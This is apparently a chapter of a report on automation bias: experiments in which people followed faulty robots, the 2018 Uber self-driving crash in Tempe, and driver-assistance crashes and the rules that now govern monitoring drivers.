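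Researchers have since tried to measure directly how much people check. In the Berlin life-support experiments, the researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones the person opened. Many people opened too few. Skipping needed readings is better evidence of complacency than missing a failure, although checking every reading may not have been the best use of their time.

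*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes earlier experiments in which participants had opened enough information to tell that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway, much like the Patriot crews in Iraq. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The participants had already checked, so saving effort on the search cannot explain their mistake, though they may have thought too little about what they saw.

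## Experiments in which people followed a faulty robot

The aids in the cockpit experiments were messages and gauges on a screen. From about 2015, researchers also tested how people respond when a robot gives them bad directions, bad advice or an odd request. Many people complied, some of them minutes after watching the robot fail. But most were meeting the robot for the first time, and nobody had trained them to supervise it. In several of the experiments, it is also hard to tell whether people trusted the robot or the researchers running the experiment.

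### A robot guide in a smoky hallway

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment, a mock fire. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

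The volunteers then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway and set off the alarm. When a volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot with its red lights on and its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in by another doorway, which had exit signs above it.

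Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Half of them had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier, and the researchers had expected those 13 to refuse. But the sample is small. Even if one person in five would normally refuse, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about one time in 18.

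The other 16 volunteers took part in follow-up studies in which the robot failed more seriously. For several, it stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, it made an obvious mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

Paul Robinette, who ran the study for a doctorate, told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must also have followed it. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives slightly different totals, with two people leaving instead of three.

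Most participants who had seen the robot get lost said afterwards that they had noticed the mistake. When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% of all participants said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this answer from what they had just done. Many had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, so they may never have compared two ways out.

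Following the robot to another exit could have seemed sensible, because the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through. Every volunteer met a robot, so the experiment can't show how many would have gone to the back of the building without one.

### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

The evacuation involved one decision per person. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, collected twelve from each participant and recorded what the person thought before hearing the robot. Each round of their simulated drone mission had the same steps:

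1. Eight aerial images flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies.
2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed. It did each in half the rounds, regardless of the right answer.
4. The participant chose again, rated their confidence again, and then decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

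The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike, and urged them to take the task seriously. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 people in the United States, online |
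| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people's final answers were right less than half the time after the robot disagreed with them. The robot disagreed at random, so it was wrong whenever the participant's first answer had been right, which was about two times in three. Over all twelve rounds, accuracy fell only about half as much as in the table, because people almost always kept their answer in the six rounds where the robot agreed.

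The advice also affected confidence, which averaged about 55 before the robot responded. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became 16 points more confident, although its agreement contained no information. Those who kept their answer after it disagreed became 8 or 9 points less confident. Those who switched to the robot's answer had been unsure, at about 50, and became hardly more confident. An employer who asks approvers how confident they are would therefore learn little about whether they are right.

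The robot's body made little difference. In the first experiment, some students sat with a life-size humanoid and others saw it projected, with no clear difference in how often they switched. In the second, people switched in 68% of cases when an animated humanoid disagreed and in 65% when a box-shaped machine disagreed in a line of text. Making a robot look less human probably won't do much to stop people deferring to it, at least in a task like this one.

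Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, and argue that participants might have spotted a faulty robot from how often it disagreed with them. But the fault was hard to spot this way, because a participant who trusted the robot would have expected about as much disagreement. Someone who expects to be right 55% of the time, and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time, should expect to disagree with it in 46% of rounds (0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.90), or five or six rounds out of twelve. The robot disagreed in six. Switching was reasonable for participants who believed the robot was good at the task, and their mistake was to assume this at the start. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

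A common proposal for reducing overreliance is to make people think for themselves before they see a machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this for life-or-death decisions, citing a study of meal planning in which similar measures helped. Yet their own participants had already committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, and still gave it up in most cases when the robot disagreed. Deciding first may help more when people can go back and check the evidence, which these participants couldn't do because the symbol was no longer visible.

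### Odd requests and a locked door

People can follow a robot without believing it is competent. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) had participants spend time with a home companion robot that either worked properly or had obvious faults. The robot then made unusual requests, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. People who met the faulty robot thought less of it but, according to Wagner and colleagues, still carried out an odd request. The type of request affected compliance more than the robot's faults did. People were less willing to do things they could not undo, according to *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017).

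Booth and colleagues ran an experiment at two Harvard dormitories, where residents need a card to get in. A small wheeled robot, steered by a hidden operator, waited at the door and asked passers-by to let it through. Signs told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and a recent email had warned them about thieves who got in this way. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

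| What the robot did | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter, carrying cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

A box of cookies and a logo raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it in anyway. People let it in during about half of the other trials, but the difference could be due to chance. Some people mentioned a bomb only when an interviewer asked about concerns afterwards, so they may not have been thinking of it at the door.

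Nobody had seen this robot fail, and holding a door for it doesn't require trust in its judgment. One student held the door only to share the video on Snapchat. People also hold doors for strangers; in 1999, undercover agents followed staff into restricted areas of US airports in 71 of 75 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about door security than about deference to machines. It suggests that warehouse workers may let a robot into a closed zone because it looks as if it has a job there.

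*See No Evil, Hear No Evil* (Stock-Homburg and Nguyen, 2023), presented at the information-systems conference ICIS, reports two experiments on office work in which people relied on a faulty social robot. The first had 210 participants and the second 438. According to Nguyen's 2025 dissertation, *When Robots Err*, the first took place inside a company and the second online. In the company, people compared themselves with the robot, concluded that it was better than they were, and complied. In the online experiment, complying made people's decisions worse, especially in tasks that involved emotions.

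People showed less automation bias with a more reliable robot. This surprised the researchers, because people usually check a machine less when it has a good record. The more reliable robot's errors may have been easier to recognise because they stood out, but the result needs repeating before a robot maker relies on it. In two further experiments, Nguyen found that people were worse at recognising fake news delivered by a robot than by a person.

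### When people stop following

The same Georgia Tech team found the opposite of its smoky-hallway result in computer simulations, where a robot offered to guide participants through a virtual maze. In one version, the robot led them badly before they faced a second maze. When the researchers described the task as an emergency in which the participant's character might die, a single failure cut the share who followed the robot by 50%. When only a one-dollar bonus was at stake, the share fell by 30%; people said they had lost trust in the robot, but that a poor guide seemed better than none.

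The team then built a virtual office that closely matched the later physical experiment. In it, a robot took either a direct or a roundabout route to a meeting room, then reappeared when an emergency began. Far fewer people followed the robot if it had taken the roundabout route. There was no such drop in the physical experiment, which used a real hallway and real smoke.

There are at least two plausible reasons why people followed the robot more readily in the physical building than in the virtual one. The smoke and alarm may have narrowed their attention to the most obvious way out. The virtual robot also asked people whether they wanted its help, which reminded them that they could refuse, while the physical robot only pointed. If the question made the difference, fewer people might blindly follow a robot that asks "Follow me, or use the exit behind you?" The Georgia Tech experiments did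 not test this separately.

Other research supports the view that people notice and dislike errors. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, a storyboard study of a domestic robot, links bigger errors to a greater loss of trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that people who learn the right answer after each decision are more willing to trust an accurate machine than an inaccurate one. Holbrook's participants never learned the right answers. People supervising robots get this kind of feedback on many tasks because the results are visible. They soon learn that a forklift drops boxes, but may never learn that it regularly passes too close to people without hitting them.

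People also seem to resist machines more on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 military field study, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned its moral authority, and none wrote that they had followed it blindly. But these self-reports may not match how participants behaved. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine had also believed they would look for more evidence first.

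### How much people know about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to see whether reliance depends on familiarity with AI. Participants decided from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The sequence is the same as in the drone experiment, though no robot was involved.

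People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most, but this group was very small. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the factual questions about AI correctly. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

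If the pattern holds for robots, a one-hour introduction to a forklift's AI could lead a new supervisor to trust it more without making them better at catching its mistakes. But the survey compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked mainly at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When an AI gave wrong advice, the public group followed it an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, after adjusting for practice scores and background. The unadjusted figures, as a share of all the trials counted, are 9.0% and 3.9%.

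The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was better tested: in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two. Neither group clearly distinguished between an AI and a human analyst, which suggests that much apparent trust in machines is ordinary willingness to take advice.

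Defense One (2026) quotes Horowitz as hopeful that training could reduce automation bias in the military, with the caveat that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The comparison between cadets and the public cannot show that training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public, and people who do hardly better than guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens this explanation. However, the two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in between.

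Both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to accept good advice, but the figure probably includes many rounds in which the person was already right. Each person had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. For 702 people, that would produce about 1,560 rounds. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer.

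### Whether participants trusted the robot or the experimenters

Laboratory volunteers generally assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm. In 1965 the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans found that many would reach for a venomous snake or put a hand in acid when asked. Most later said they had been sure somebody had made the task safe. A person who follows a robot through fake smoke might be reasoning the same way, and if so, the result is weak evidence of how people would behave in a real fire.

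This objection applies most strongly to the evacuation experiment. The researchers had told the volunteers to follow the robot, and several people dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed whether or not they found the emergency realistic. This does little to answer the objection, because someone who finds the smoke convincing can still assume the researchers have a plan.

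The broken robot doesn't rule out the possibility that people followed because they trusted the researchers. An experimenter had openly declared it unreliable, but when it appeared again with its lights on, people could reasonably have concluded that somebody had repaired it. The virtual office is better evidence. Its participants also knew that they were in an experiment and faced no danger, yet many refused to follow a robot that had got lost, so trust in the researchers can't fully explain why people followed the robot in the physical experiments.

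Nobody in the drone experiment expected to be hurt, so the objection takes a different form. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner that would help, and students may have assumed they would not supply a useless one. Holbrook and colleagues tested for a related motive, deference to authority. People who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, which suggests that they trusted its ability. But they rated it after the task, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. Their belief in its ability may also have come from the researchers' introduction.

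Salem's participants could have assumed the letters were props and someone would replace the plant. Their reluctance to do irreversible things shows they did not treat the whole situation as a game, but they may have thought the smaller requests were harmless.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the dormitory experiment. Passers-by had no contact with the researchers before they met the robot, and the researchers excluded people who had already heard about the study. Some students may have assumed that the university had approved the robot, but people could make the same mistake about a real intruder, so this doesn't undermine the result. However, this experiment depends less than the others on trust in a robot's competence.

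Employees also assume that somebody responsible has checked the equipment. A worker who follows a forklift's bad suggestion because "the company wouldn't have bought it if it didn't work" trusts the employer more than the machine, but the pallet still ends up in the wrong place. A researcher trying to predict behaviour in a warehouse would therefore want to measure trust in the organisation too. The source of that trust does affect the remedy, since a display that shows the robot's limits won't help much if people believe that someone else has already dealt with those limits.

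### Bystanders, advice-takers and operators

A supervisor of driverless forklifts has a different job from most of these participants. Wagner and colleagues likewise distinguish an operator, who can take control of a robot, from an evacuee, who can only decide whether to follow it.

| Person | Could they overrule the robot? | Could they check it? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuee in the smoke | Only by walking away | By looking for exit signs | None |
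| Drone-task participant | Yes | No, the symbol had gone | An explanation and one practice round |
| Dormitory resident | By refusing to open the door | By calling the security guard | General warnings about intruders |
| West Point cadet | Yes | Yes, in the easier rounds | Education in AI and five practice rounds |
| Forklift supervisor | By stopping the forklift | On camera, if there is time | Training on that forklift |

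The evacuation and dormitory results apply most directly to people who encounter a robot they are not in charge of, such as a hospital visitor getting directions from a delivery robot. Designers should assume that many of these people will do what the robot indicates. A sign telling them to use their own judgment is weak protection, particularly in an emergency.

The drone experiment is closer to approving a machine's decision, but participants could not look at the evidence again, so it measures how people weigh a machine's opinion against an uncertain memory. A forklift supervisor who can look at the aisle again is in a better position, and the aircraft experiment gives some idea of how much better. People who could check there followed wrong advice in roughly a tenth to a fifth of cases, whereas participants in the drone task changed their answer in about six out of ten disagreements with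 the machine. The tasks and the ways of counting differ too much to attribute the whole gap to checking. Still, before accepting a language-model planner that shows only its conclusion, an employer should ask what the approver can compare that conclusion with.

Experiments in which people control a robot are more reassuring about whether they lose trust in it when it performs badly. Wagner and colleagues describe work by Munjal Desai and colleagues in which operators could interrupt a robot that was driving itself, and they trusted it less when it performed poorly. A 2011 meta-analysis led by Peter Hancock likewise found that a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust. But a robot's mistakes can only reduce operators' trust if the operators notice them.

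All the faulty robots in this section pointed, spoke or asked for something, so participants knew there was a decision to make. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their aircraft task could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The drone and evacuation experiments did not measure omission errors either. A supervisor on the loop often has to notice a hazard while the machine keeps operating normally and sends no message.

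## Watching a self-driving car: the Tempe crash of 2018 and driver assistance since

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A trained operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The car logged what its software registered, and a camera filmed the operator's face, so investigators could compare the two almost to the tenth of a second.

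### The last six seconds

The table follows the reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB determines causes but does not assign legal blame.

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car did | What the operator did |
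|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | Drove at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Kept its speed | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Kept its speed | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Kept its speed | Kept looking down |
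| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then riding along the next lane | Kept its speed | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle, still in its path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Watched the road |
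| 0.02 | No change | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | No change | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Had not yet braked |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the positions it had recorded and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered pedestrians who did.

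Once the software predicted a collision, it paused for a second to check whether the hazard was real and to let the operator take over. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Uber also limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact.

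Uber's braking limits probably mattered more than the pause. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Based on police braking tests, full braking would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, or slowed it to about 15 mph at impact if the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond. Under Uber's limits, braking at once would have slowed it only to between 30 and 35 mph at impact.

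### What Uber had changed before the crash

The car, a Volvo XC90, came with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate the system's performance. But when a British research centre tested the same car model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict with Volvo's braking system by changing its own radars' frequency, and left the braking on.

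Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a tablet and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might not have spotted Herzberg sooner, since pairs of students did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulator, but would probably have noticed that the operator was watching television.

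According to the NTSB, the operator's phone was streaming a show for the whole trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, often enough to become complacent.

Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It filmed them, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier.

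### Who took the blame

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture
- Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment
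- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing

Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a county attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

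Accounts differ on what she was looking at. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone on her knee. She had told investigators she was using the tablet, but its records showed no input at the time. If the lawyers were right, the distraction came partly from her employer, though she still wasn't watching the road.

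*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) described this kind of outcome two years before the crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which MIT Technology Review later compared with the Uber crash.

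The argument fits the way Uber designed the job. The company removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, then relied on one person to monitor the car, a task that decades of research had shown people do badly. The operator's lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time. Uber also faced consequences, though not in criminal court. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing, as Meyer (2019) reported. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that the company announced the sale of its self-driving unit in 2020.

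The argument fits less well on control. Herzberg was in plain view under streetlights, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. That estimate is cautious because it subtracts the car's full stopping time from the time available to react. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so full braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact should still have been enough. Vasquez therefore had more control than the people Elish mainly had in mind, and chose to stream a show.

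Her share of the blame doesn't reduce Uber's. A company that expects some operators to look away has to plan for it, even if each operator who does so is at fault. Elish's concept is useful for spotting cases where people blame only the person closest to the accident, but it doesn't provide a way to divide responsibility, which civil courts can do. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash, and the rest to a driver who had been reaching for a dropped phone while using the company's Autopilot system.

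### Who watches and who takes over

Engineers describe automated cars with a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International, called J3016. For the person in the driver's seat, the important differences are these:

| Level | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | The driver | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
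| 4 | The car, within set areas and conditions | The car, by bringing itself to a safe state |
| 5 | The car, everywhere | The car |

Today's common driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed together, are Level 2. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is Level 4.

An automation level describes what a system is meant to do, which may differ from what the person in the car has to do. The NTSB classed Uber's software as Level 4 based on what it was intended to do, while *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, calls the car Level 3. In practice, Vasquez had the job of a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road constantly and intervene without being prompted. The article asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It is not reasonable to expect a response to an alert that comes 0.2 seconds before impact, but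 her job was to spot the hazard before any alert.

A Level 3 driver, by contrast, may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals. Researchers can measure how long this takes, starting from the signal. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they had been holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent.

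Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent situations. Half of those who had been reading needed more than about six seconds, and the slowest takeover in the study took almost 26 seconds.

| Takeover time | Distance travelled at 70 mph |
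|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds, the average across studies | 85 metres |
| 6 seconds, typical after reading without urgency | 190 metres |
| 10 seconds, the minimum notice in UN rules for Level 3 lane-keeping | 310 metres |
| 26 seconds, the slowest driver | 810 metres |

UN Regulation 157 requires the car to give drivers at least ten seconds' warning before a planned handover. That would be enough for most drivers but not all, so the regulation also requires the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers can also be holding the wheel before they are in full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

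These takeover times don't apply directly to Level 2, where the car may never issue a takeover request. The driver first has to notice that something is wrong, which can take any amount of time if they are looking elsewhere. A manufacturer that cites a takeover time of 2.7 seconds for a driver-assistance system leaves out this step, which is the hardest part of the task.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

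Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. In early 2024 two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before either impact.

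The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times and at the road three times:

| Looked at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

At about 75 mph, his car covered 167 metres in those five seconds. Moments earlier, the driver of the car ahead had changed lanes to avoid the stopped vehicle. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise, and named the car's inability to detect the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor.

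The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and drove at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 Newsday reported that the case had no trial date. The NTSB also faulted Ford for allowing such speeds in hands-free mode. The car had a system that reads speed limits, but drivers could leave it off or set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph.

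Ford replied that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. This is consistent with the NTSB's findings but omits the main problem, which is that above 65 mph the adaptive cruise control in these cars does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the system might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in traffic. The cars had a separate emergency braking system, but Ford did not expect it to recognise a stationary car reliably in such conditions.

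Uber had held back its brakes for the same reason. In both designs, engineers reduced false alarms by leaving some real hazards to the driver. That trade-off can be sensible if the driver is watching and knows about it. Ford's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not say that it does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph.

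### What crash reports reveal about driver assistance

The largest US investigation of a Level 2 system concerned Tesla's Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds.

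These drivers had longer to react than an attentive operator would have had in Tempe, so slow reflexes can't explain most of the 59 crashes. But the figures cover only crashes, and don't show how often drivers noticed a hazard in time or how the same people would have driven without Autopilot.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving system had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. That system also requires constant supervision. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office has also investigated BlueCruise.

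The crash reports that NHTSA collects can't be used to rank manufacturers by safety, because some carmakers find out about a larger share of their crashes than others. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. Most other carmakers reported fewer than 32 each. But Tesla's cars automatically send the company data about crashes, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it in an online forum.

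### How driver monitoring works

A car can monitor whether its driver is paying attention. Older systems measure small turning forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones use an infrared camera to estimate the direction of the head and eyes, and sound a warning when the driver looks away for too long.

The two Fords let drivers look away from the road for five seconds. After that, the car warned the driver with a message, then with sounds and further signals, and finally slowed down by itself. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road only 4% of the time without triggering a warning.

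The San Antonio driver did something similar, apparently without trying to fool the system. The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds it classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he spent four of them looking at the screen. No single glance exceeded two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends in its guidance for designing car screens. Together, the glances were dangerous because he never looked at the road long enough to recognise the stopped car.

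In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was looking towards the windscreen but holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera that monitors the driver sits on the steering column, and its view doesn't include anything above the wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position in the same model, the camera recorded a driver watching the road. The system also wasn't designed to detect drunkenness, so even a driver with her eyes on the road could have been unfit to supervise the car.

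The camera therefore measures gaze, which is necessary for supervising a car but not sufficient. Better software could detect phones and unusual patterns of glances, but it would have more difficulty detecting a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about work.

### Rules for monitoring drivers

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter standard than Ford's system met. To get full credit, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard should have warned him again before the crash. He might not have heeded the warning, since two in the previous half-minute had not kept his eyes on the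 road.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for Level 2 systems in countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. The driver stays responsible, and the car must check that they are engaged. The car must warn a driver whose eyes have been off the road for five seconds, escalate the warnings if the driver doesn't respond, and eventually stop. If the driver repeatedly fails to engage, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip. Manufacturers must also avoid names and advertising that exaggerate what the system can do.

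Unlike a single warning, the lockout gives drivers a reason to change their habits. But five seconds is a long time at motorway speed, and the same limit in the Fords did not prevent either crash. The regulation is more useful for making carmakers responsible for keeping drivers engaged than as proof that drivers of certified cars are attentive.

Since July 2026, the EU has separately required distraction warnings in all new cars, including during ordinary driving. The United States has no equivalent standard. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB called for better monitoring and federal performance standards.

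### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

Drivers need some kind of check because partial automation encourages them to do other things. Studies reviewed by the NTSB, the latest from 2025, found that people used their phones and screens more with Level 2 systems than when driving manually. Some also found longer glances away from the road.

Warnings bring drivers' eyes back to the road, at least briefly. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, 14 people drove Teslas for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Most responded within seconds, and after the first week far fewer warnings escalated. But as the drivers gained experience, they also learned that the system didn't enforce constant supervision, and they went back to other activities sooner once a warning had stopped.

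Those Teslas monitored drivers mainly through steering force, and a camera that measures gaze would close some of the loopholes in that system. The San Antonio crash shows that inattentive drivers can pass a camera's checks too. If a carmaker reports fewer warnings after an update, its drivers may have become more attentive or only better at avoiding warnings. To tell which, researchers would need to measure how often drivers notice hazards.

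The evidence on crashes is much thinner. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Those crashes show that the update didn't solve the problem, but not whether it reduced the crash rate. Calculating the change in rate would require the number of miles driven with Autopilot on comparable roads before and after the update.

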